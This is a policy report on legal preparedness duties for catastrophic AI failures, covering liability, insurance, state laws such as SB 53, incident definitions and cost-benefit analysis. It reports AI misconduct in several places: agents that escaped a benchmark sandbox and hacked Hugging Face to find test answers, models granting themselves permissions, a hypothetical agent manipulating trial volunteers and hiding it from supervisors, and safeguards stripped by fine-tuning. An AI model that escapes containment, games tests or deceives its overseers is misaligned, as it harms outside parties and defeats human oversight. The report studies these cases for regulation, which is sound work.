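# Requiring AI developers to prepare for rare, severe failures: how to design the rules and judge their cost

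## What it means to require preparation for rare, severe AI failures

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It is trained at great cost on huge amounts of data, and it can write code, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on its own. Frontier developers are the companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Laws usually identify them by computing power and revenue. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act presumes a model poses a "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

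Legislators in Europe and several American states now want AI developers to prepare for failures that are unlikely in any given year but would kill many people or cause very large losses. A preparedness duty is a legal requirement to have plans, capabilities or safeguards in place before such a failure happens. Nuclear operators and airlines have had such duties for decades. AI developers have a much shorter record of accidents to learn from, and the accidents could take quite different forms.

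### Three routes to a severe failure

People can misuse a model that works as designed. Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describe an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked a Meta model how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on extra training that removed the safeguards, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice on recreating the virus. Arbel and colleagues point out that instructions are not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. But having them would remove one obstacle for a group that already had the laboratory skills, and in a severe case the result could be an epidemic.

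Loss of control means that a system pursues something its operators did not want and works around them to get it. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, imagines an AI agent that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into enrolling and does not report the difficulty to its supervisors. Some volunteers suffer terrible side effects. A more calculating system might behave well until it had enough access to do much greater harm. Models have already shown milder signs of such behaviour. In the filing for its stock-market listing, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, Anthropic discloses that models have got round network restrictions and granted themselves permissions.

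An AI system in a critical use can malfunction even if no criminal misuses it and the system isn't scheming. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, gives the example of a system instructed to save energy at water treatment plants. The system stops powering the plants, which saves energy but leaves a city without clean water. Kolt also describes a variant in which the system learns to cut the power only when the operators will not notice, and the malfunction starts to become a loss of control. The difference matters for planning an emergency response, because an off switch is probably enough in the first case, but in the second the system may already have found a way around it.

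### Walls and fire escapes

We can sort the measures a developer might take as we would sort fire safety measures, into prevention, preparedness, response and recovery. Fire-resistant walls are prevention because they make a small fire less likely to become a large one. A fire escape is preparedness because people have to build it, keep it clear and practise using it before a fire, even though in most buildings it never saves anyone. Response is what people do during the fire, when they climb down the escape and the fire brigade arrives. Recovery includes rehousing the tenants, rebuilding, and finding out what went wrong.

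For a frontier developer, training a model to refuse requests for weapons instructions is prevention, while having a tested procedure for cutting a model off from all its users within minutes is preparedness. Using the procedure is response, and bringing hospitals or banks that relied on the model safely back into service is recovery. Preparedness duties in law often cover some prevention too, but failures in prevention tend to be noticed sooner. Users try a model's refusals every day, so a developer soon learns when they fail. A shutdown procedure can stop working without anyone finding out until someone tries to use it. A company that trusts its preventive measures also sees the least reason to pay for preparedness.

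### Why a clean record proves little

The standard measure of a risk is its expected loss, the probability of the event multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose a catastrophe costing $50 billion has a one in a hundred chance of happening each year. Its expected loss is $500 million a year. Two hundred routine faults a year at $1 million each come to $200 million. The catastrophe is the larger problem, but in 99 years out of 100 the accident statistics include only the routine faults.

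The absence of a catastrophe so far does not show that the danger isn't real. The table gives the chance of seeing no catastrophe over a period, assuming each year carries the same independent risk.

| True annual chance | No event in 4 years | No event in 10 years | No event in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 66% | 35% | 4% |
| 1 in 100 | 96% | 90% | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.6% | 99% | 97% |

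A few years without an AI catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. OpenAI released ChatGPT four years ago, and even if the annual chance of a catastrophe had been one in ten since then, there would probably have been none. Ten years without a catastrophe would barely help distinguish an annual chance of one in a hundred from one in a thousand. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should end up about 52% confident in the lower figure. Ruling out a one in a hundred annual chance with 95% confidence would take 298 years without a catastrophe. Even these calculations overstate the evidence, because they assume the risk is constant. Developers replace their models every few months, so a good record comes partly from systems that nobody uses any more.

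### Why firms may prepare too little

Kolt argues that developers don't have enough reason to prepare for these failures unless the law requires it. Leading laboratories compete to show the best performance, and spending time or money on safety can make them fall behind. They also bear only a fraction of the harm they might cause. Kolt gives the example of a tool that writes computer code with hidden security flaws. The programmers who use it suffer a little, but most of the damage is to people who use the finished software, have never heard of the tool, and would struggle to prove where the flaw came from. Each of them may have lost too little to bother suing. Economists call this kind of harm to others a negative externality, and their usual example is pollution.

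A third weakness appears when a firm is what lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning that the harm it causes could exceed what it owns. Suppose a firm worth $20 billion sells a product that could cause a $200 billion disaster, and a precaution would cut the annual chance of that disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution would save society $1 billion a year in expected losses. The owners can lose only $20 billion, so it would save them only $100 million a year. If the precaution costs $300 million a year, a firm that considers only its own losses will not buy it.

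The bankruptcy argument applies less clearly to real AI developers than it used to. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which developers could survive a sudden $20 billion liability. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plainly could, but many of the start-ups could not. Trout used figures from mid-2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. By June 2026, the company could have been heading for a listing at more than $1 trillion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). A company's market value is not cash and would fall fast after a disaster. Even so, the argument is now much weaker for the largest developers facing a $20 billion liability, though it still holds for disasters costing trillions.

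Trout came to think, with some surprise, that racing distorts AI companies' decisions more than the prospect of bankruptcy does. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion in cash against an accident. Competition pushes firms to fix everyday faults, because a model that invents facts loses customers, but precautions against something that may never happen don't attract any. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites press reports of hurried safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. This evidence is suggestive, but researchers have some interest in calling for more research, and Trout works for a company that insures AI. If racing is the main problem, that favours a rule over an appeal to conscience, because a rule that binds every competitor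 keeps a careful firm from falling behind.

### Making developers pay afterwards

The main alternative to a preparedness duty is to let developers choose their own precautions and make them pay for any harm that results. Developers know their systems better than any regulator does, and a company that expects to pay has a reason to use that knowledge. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues for this approach against van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who see lawsuits as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives.

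Existing American law imposes a weak version of this requirement. In a negligence case, the victim must show that the developer omitted a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and that would have prevented the injury. Weil observes that when a driver hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Likewise, a court would probably examine how a developer tested its model, but not whether the developer should have released something so poorly understood. Kierans and colleagues are more hopeful. They cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owners at fault for having no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, and they conclude that voluntary safety standards already carry legal weight. But a radio was cheap compared with the cargo, and everybody knew how to fit one, whereas there may be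 no known precaution against the worst AI hazards.

Weil would therefore apply strict liability, which makes developers pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful, as it does people who use dynamite or keep tigers. Strict liability is not enough when the harm is too large for any company to pay for, or when no court is left to hear the case. To address these catastrophes, Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. If an AI system does modest harm in a way that could easily have been disastrous, as in the clinical trial, the court would also charge the developer for the larger risk.

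The scheme works only if near misses are common. If a court can collect at most *M* from a developer, and *N* near misses happen for every catastrophe, then the damages can add up to at most *N* × *M*. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of insurance. If that is the most a court can collect, damages could match a harm of $20 trillion if there were 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but only $200 billion if there were ten. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so a million deaths would count as a harm of $10 trillion, and matching it would take 500 near misses. Nobody knows the true ratio of near misses to catastrophes. Weil accepts that if near misses are rare, society may need a backstop such as government approval before release.

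In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil conceded that heavy damages could also lead companies to eliminate the near misses that serve as warnings while doing little about the catastrophe itself. Weil proposes weighting damages towards near misses whose prevention would also make the catastrophe less likely, but a court would need to know a good deal about AI to do that.

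Legislators can also limit or remove liability. In April, Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that OpenAI was backing a state bill to shield frontier developers from liability for mass deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage, unless they had acted intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill, and experts told Munis it was unlikely to pass.

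Compulsory insurance could repair part of this. It would provide money to back the promise to pay, and an insurer risking its own capital would have reason to inspect the developer. Whether this works depends on how the mandate is designed. Trout expects little from a broad mandate with limits around $100 million, since insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout prefers a mandate that covers only the few leading developers and only catastrophic risks, with at least $2 billion of cover each and no self-insurance. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to write that cover, so the developers would have to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as American nuclear operators eventually did.

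The nuclear industry provides mixed evidence. The operators' mutual insurer requires them to belong to an industry body that inspects every plant, and Trout regards the result as unusually good self-regulation. But the operators set up this system after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and a conventional insurer was already covering them at the time of the accident.

Today's market is far from either design. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models covers up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, and the head of one specialist insurer says that cover on the scale the big developers want "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". A broker quoted in *The coverage gap* thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. But they cannot price a fault in one widely used model that sets off thousands of claims at once,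 because insurance depends on most customers not making claims at the same time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the limit of private capacity in the low tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic warns investors in its IPO filing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

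Liability and insurance are thus most useful for harms that are serious, can be compensated, and happen often enough to learn from. They remain useful alongside a mandate because no regulator can list every failure in advance. Arbel and colleagues, who favour regulation before harm occurs, also value lawsuits as an early warning of dangerous systems. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) goes further, arguing that policy has relied too heavily on prevention because many harms appear only after release.

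### The case that existing law is enough

Some observers doubt that rare, severe AI failures call for a special duty to prepare. *Artificial intelligence on trial*, written by Loughran and Jones for the risk-analysis firm Moody's, describes the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal technology". On this view, companies will be slow to adopt AI for critical work, its effects will spread over decades, and society will have time to respond. Courts have handled such technologies before and have begun to handle AI cases. In a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal court let a product-liability claim against a chatbot company go ahead. Developers also have a selfish reason to prevent disasters, because causing one would ruin their reputation and perhaps their whole industry, as nuclear operators discovered.

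This argument has merit, and a mandate carries its own risks. Weil, who is critical of current law, doubts that a regulator could write rules that would make frontier AI safe, short of banning models above some level of capability. A bad rule could lock developers into precautions that do not work. There is a separate dispute about how much that would cost.

The argument from time is strongest for malfunctions, because the people who run power grids and hospitals choose how quickly to hand work over to AI. It is much weaker for misuse, because someone who wants help with a pathogen needs only a model and a laboratory and doesn't have to wait for cautious institutions to adopt the technology. Shared reputation is also an unreliable protection, since a reckless firm keeps the gains from its haste while its competitors share the damage to its reputation. The nuclear operators did police one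 another, but they did so under a federal regulator that could take away their licences.

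## Defining which failures, developers and incidents the duty covers

In September 2025, California enacted the first American law aimed at rare, severe AI failures, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It requires developers to publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk", the law's term for the harms it targets, and to report certain incidents to the state. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, thinks the states probably coordinated, because the laws share their scope and main definitions. New York's law also creates an oversight office, and Illinois's requires an annual independent audit.

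### The laws and bills in December 2026

| Instrument | Severe harm it targets | Developers covered | Deadline for the first report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage | Models trained with over 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
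| New York's RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Takes effect in January 2027; many duties start in 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | "Systemic risk", with no fixed number of deaths or euros | Models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 operations; no revenue test | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
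| China's emergency plan and guidelines | AI incidents, graded by severity | Providers of generative AI; no computing or revenue test | Hours, under separate cybersecurity rules | Plan in force; guidelines voluntary |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | At least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage, or a loss of control without either | Over $100 million of computing; at least $500 million revenue from the technology | 15 days | Bill, not law |

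Developers of general-purpose models have owed duties under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, gives a developer two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

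China relies on its general emergency arrangements. The government's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, lists AI safety among the risks officials should monitor. That year, a national standards committee also published guidelines on how providers of generative AI should grade and handle incidents. Neither document singles out the most capable models.

Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require developers to be able to shut down their systems. It was in committee in August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Members of both parties have proposed other bills, whose requirements include audits and incident reporting, but the lawyer Jonathan Tam noted in November in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that none had become law.

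California may soon go further. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, two years after he vetoed a tougher bill (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18, after the state consulted four outside experts, including the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office. According to the governor's summary, the report recommends baseline standards written by the state, independent testing, emergency shutdown powers and possible limits on AI systems that design their own successors (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). It also recommends wider incident reporting and shortening the reporting deadline from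 15 days to 48 hours (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The recommendations have no legal force, but legislators can introduce bills from December 7.

### Which failures count

To count as a catastrophic risk under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a failure must be large enough and have the right kind of cause. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also do at least one of the following:

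- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This list covers misuse and loss of control better than ordinary malfunctions. For example, the system described earlier, which saves energy by cutting the power to a city's water treatment plants, might only be following a badly worded instruction. It would not have helped anyone build a weapon or evaded anyone's control, and a prosecutor would struggle to call the result murder, so the failure might fall outside SB 53 even if it killed hundreds of people. If the system had hidden the power cuts from its operators, the same deaths would probably count. The Kill Switch Act avoids this gap by covering any conduct that the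 developer or operator did not intend, provided it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.

The two texts also differ on which financial losses count. SB 53 counts only damage to property and excludes falls in share value. An outage that cost businesses $2 billion in lost trade might therefore not count, while the "economic damages" in the Kill Switch Act would probably include it. If criminals used one model to commit a thousand frauds of $2 million each, a developer could also argue that these were a thousand separate incidents and so did not meet the "single incident" requirement.

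Lower thresholds give a regulator more cases to learn from. If accidents that are twice as deadly are half as common, a threshold of ten deaths covers five times as many accidents as a threshold of 50. But an accident that kills ten people is still a serious disaster, and a regulator that waits for one will have very few cases even with the lower threshold.

### Which developers count

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Computing power is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount. But an outsider has some chance of checking it, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet measure the model's dangerous capabilities.

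The Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in dollars instead, at $100 million of computing at market prices. The two thresholds are currently similar. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, so SB 53 gradually covers more of them. But $100 million also buys more operations each year, so a model as capable as today's best would eventually fall below the Kill Switch Act's threshold. Both texts provide for yearly reviews. California's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature, while the Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security update the definitions by rule.

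Revenue thresholds are meant to spare small companies, but revenue has little to do with danger. A start-up with a powerful unreleased model and no customers could cause as much harm as a company that sells to millions. SB 53 partly allows for this by requiring every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. But its fines apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The Kill Switch Act would cover only companies that offer their technology to others and earn at least $500 million from it, so it would miss a company that trained a dangerous model only for its own use.

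The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is ten times lower than California's and has no revenue test, so it covers more developers. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

### Reporting after harm or after a warning

A law can require a report once harm has happened, or once there are signs that it might. Deaths and injuries are easy to verify and hard for a developer to dispute. But by the time 50 people have died, the police and hospitals already know about the disaster. The developer's report comes too late to prevent the first attack, though it may reveal that AI was involved, which could help officials stop a second.

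Warning signs of a failure are harder to define than the failure itself. The Kill Switch Act lists a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that definition could include a chatbot that misunderstands a request. If the definition is too broad, officials will receive so many trivial reports that they may miss an important one.

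According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, so most of the final definition depends on injury or death. The only remaining category that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer has to interpret several vague words to know whether to report.

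A high rate of false alarms is manageable if the total number of reports is small. Suppose the leading developers together send in 500 warning reports a year, of which five reveal a serious weakness and the other 99 per cent are false alarms. If each report takes 20 hours to review, the total is 10,000 hours a year, or about six full-time analysts. Employing them would cost little compared with a $1 billion disaster, provided they can recognise the five reports that matter. The workload would be far larger if the definition covered millions of failed attempts to trick a chatbot.

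It would be better to choose events that happen early and are easy to recognise. Examples include a model reaching the internet from a test environment meant to be sealed, or gaining access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Engineers can usually tell whether these events happened without first agreeing on how much the risk has risen. The Kill Switch Act already lists unauthorised access to weights as a form of loss of control.

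### How the laws apply to the 2026 incidents

In July, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI systems can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had deliberately made the models less likely to refuse such work, according to a company post quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. The models were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the outside, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers.

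OpenAI staff later revealed in a talk covered by Fortune (2026) that the models ran as many separate agents, which coordinated through message boards without human help. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, and Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face described the intrusion publicly on July 16, KQED reported, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source the following week.

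SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time. Here is how the breach compares with the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury | No death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
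| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports. Jonathan Snow, a senior official there, told a state hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. LawAI, a legal research institute, found it "far from clear" whether the breach was reportable under the California, New York and Illinois definitions.

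The doubt comes from the deception category. The exception for tests probably does not apply, because ExploitGym tested hacking, not whether models would deceive OpenAI. Hundreds of agents attacking an outside company without supervision is also reasonable evidence of increased risk. It is less clear whether the agents used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer", since exploiting a software flaw to get out of a sandbox is not obviously deception. The case for reporting would be much stronger if the agents disguised their activity from OpenAI's monitors. This is a strange distinction for a safety law to depend on, because an agent that escapes openly can do as much damage as one that deceives its developer.

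The New York and Illinois laws would probably have left the same doubt. National Law Review's summary of the Illinois law lists nearly identical categories. The main difference would have been the deadline, which is 72 hours after the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

Even if the Kill Switch Act had been law, it might not have covered the breach either. It excludes anything that happens inside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in a structured test. Its definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so one could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the sandbox. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a developer could reply that the whole run was a test. Lieu's draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face described the attack, so the wording understandably does not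 address it. A revised version should state that the exclusion ends once a system affects anyone outside the test.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted in Common Dreams, raised a different objection, that calling the models "rogue" is misleading because OpenAI gave them a task and they pursued it with a badly designed measure of success. This matters for the Kill Switch Act, which defines loss of control by whether the goal was unintended. OpenAI wanted the models to score well on ExploitGym, but not to attack Hugging Face to do so. A definition based on unauthorised actions instead of unintended goals would avoid this argument.

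The argument that reporting was compulsory was strongest under EU rules. The Code of Practice treats cyberattacks as a type of serious cybersecurity breach and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them, even if no one is hurt. But the EU's duties apply to models on the market, and one of the two models had not been released, so a lawyer could dispute that reporting was required.

In June, an OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Nobody died, so SB 53 would have required a report only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in the way described above. That report would have gone to California. SB 53 lets officials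 pass reports to the federal government and state agencies, but it does not provide for telling a foreign government that an AI agent has broken into its systems.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, and none of them triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, he had to rely on older laws. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the complaint alleges a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

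The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to prefer disclosure to detailed rules. But a disclosure law informs the government only about the incidents it covers, and the year's most widely discussed AI incident appears not to have been covered.

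### What near misses add

The Hugging Face breach was a near miss, since a similar attack on a hospital network could have killed people. Near misses are useful for estimating rates because they are far more common than catastrophes. After a year with no catastrophe, the true rate of catastrophes could still be as high as about three a year, at 95% confidence. If a developer recorded 80 escapes from its test environments in a year, the true rate of escapes would probably be between 63 and 100 a year, provided the escapes were independent.

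To estimate catastrophic risk from a count of escapes, we have to multiply the count by the chance that an escape leads to a catastrophe. If one escape in 20 leads to an attack on an outside system, and one such attack in 500 causes a catastrophe, then one escape in 10,000 causes a catastrophe in this way.

80 × 1/20 × 1/500 = 0.008 catastrophes a year, or one every 125 years

Incident reports can supply the 80 and, after a while, the one in 20. The one in 500 has to come from experiments and judgement, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The calculation still helps, because if better sandboxes halve the number of escapes and the other figures stay the same, the estimated risk also halves, whatever the true value of the last figure.

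The other figures may change. A more capable model might escape less often but do more damage when it does, or become better at hiding its escapes. Companies might also stop the visible near misses without making a catastrophe any less likely, a problem Weil concedes for heavy damages. A rise in reports can also mean that monitoring has improved. A regulator therefore needs to know how each incident happened and what stopped it, as well as how many there were.

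*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the broader problem as an evidence dilemma. Governments may lock in policies that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. The paper presents SB 53 as a way to produce the missing evidence, but says California still needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Near misses are the obvious source of more evidence. SB 53 already requires large developers to report incidents and to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could mention near misses, but the law does not require a count.

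### Why firms under-report

A company that reports a near miss may immediately face lawsuits, bad publicity and questions from investors, and the details may help attackers. Much of the benefit of reporting goes to other companies, which can fix the same weakness before it hurts them. So a company can sincerely want the industry to share near misses and still prefer not to publicise its own.

According to Bonta's complaint, as Xinhua reports it, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If those figures are right, they suggest that voluntary disclosure gives a poor count of incidents. They don't prove that OpenAI broke a reporting rule, since the law may not have required it to report any of the incidents, and some may have been trivial. Other developers may have disclosed an even smaller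 share, but nobody has published comparable figures for them.

The lawsuit may also make the problem worse. OpenAI publicly linked its own models to the Hugging Face breach, and California sued it within four months. Rivals could reasonably conclude that it is safer to say little. But Bonta has a duty to act if a company endangered the public, and a promise never to sue anyone who reports would protect careless companies. American aviation offers a compromise. Since 1976, pilots have been able to send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

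SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries without identifying details. The law also protects certain employees who disclose serious dangers to the authorities. But it does not reduce the penalty for companies that come forward, and it gives them no reason to report near misses that fall outside its definition of an incident.

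A shorter deadline will help only if companies look for incidents. SB 53's 15-day deadline and the proposed 48-hour one both start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring can comply while discovering few incidents. When a company does notice an incident, the shorter deadline makes a substantial difference. The Hugging Face attack lasted about 60 hours. If OpenAI had discovered it at the start, a 48-hour deadline would have required it to tell officials before the attack ended, while a 15-day deadline could have left them uninformed for almost two weeks afterwards. Early reports will contain mistakes, but SB 53 already lets developers amend them.

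### State rules or federal rules

Congress could make many of these details irrelevant by overriding state law, known as pre-emption. Technology companies have pressed for a single national standard. At a December debate reported in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, the industry representative Matt Schruers argued that conflicting state rules are hard to follow and burden small businesses most. He cited laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can collect to do it. Megan Stokes, who works for the same trade association, made a similar argument about start-ups in CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.

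This complaint is much weaker for laws on severe AI failures than for laws on chatbots or children's safety. The three state laws share their main definitions, and most of their duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Where the deadlines differ, a developer can satisfy all three by meeting the shortest. The patchwork could become a bigger problem as other states pass their own laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists frontier AI bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, but it describes states as converging on published safety frameworks.

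A better argument for federal rules is that an engineered virus or a runaway cyberattack would not stop at a state border, and a state emergency office has less access to intelligence than the federal government does. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who opposes broad pre-emption, accepted at the same debate that catastrophic risks crossing state lines are a federal matter. He wants states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He still criticised the proposed Frontier AI Act for blocking state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". That is only a slight exaggeration, since ChatGPT was released four years ago.

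The dispute therefore depends largely on what Congress would put in place of the state laws. Alan Butler, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wants the federal law to match the strongest state protections. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, has asked the incoming Democratic Congress to build on the state laws rather than override them. The Trump administration has used an executive order to hinder some state AI laws and reduce funding for states that pass them, according to the lawyer Gabe Maldoff in Goodwin's *Why State AI Laws Are Piling Up* (2026). If Congress replaced the state laws with a weak standard or none, developers would have less to comply with and the government would learn less about their near misses.

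Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three state laws let developers meet certain duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards. In California, a developer that chooses this route and then breaks the federal standard also breaks state law. The federal government has so far offered little that could qualify. SB 53 would accept only federal incident-reporting standards that are at least roughly as strict as its own. The White House accord that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies joined in September is a voluntary pledge to set up monitoring teams, outside audits and board oversight.

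## Estimating whether the preparation is worth its cost

Regulators often judge a safety rule by a cost-benefit test. They estimate what the rule would cost, put a price on the harm, estimate how much less likely the rule would make that harm, and compare the totals. For rare, severe AI failures, the reduction in probability is hard to estimate because nobody can count catastrophes with and without the rule. Break-even analysis partly avoids this problem. We calculate how much the rule would have to reduce the probability of harm for its benefits to equal its cost, then judge whether a reduction that large is believable.

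### A break-even example

American agencies use a dollar value for preventing one death, called the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that agencies estimate this value by asking people what they would pay to reduce a small risk of dying, or by looking at the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

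Suppose a preparedness duty costs developers a total of $100 million a year. If each life is valued at $10 million, a failure that kills 50 people and does $1 billion of damage causes a loss of $1.5 billion. To break even, the duty must reduce the yearly probability of such a failure by the cost divided by the loss.

| Failure | Loss | Cut in yearly probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths and $1 billion of damage | $1.5 billion | 6.7 percentage points (1 in 15) |
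| 1,000 deaths and $10 billion of damage | $20 billion | 0.5 percentage points (1 in 200) |
| 100,000 deaths | $1 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million deaths | $10 trillion | 1 in 100,000 |

The duty doesn't look worth its cost for the smallest failure in the table. Even if the duty prevented every such failure, they would have to happen at least once every 15 years without it for the duty to pay for itself. A failure can also meet SB 53's threshold through deaths alone. If it killed 50 people without the property damage, the duty would have to cut its annual probability by 20 percentage points. If it killed a million people, a reduction far too small to detect would be enough.

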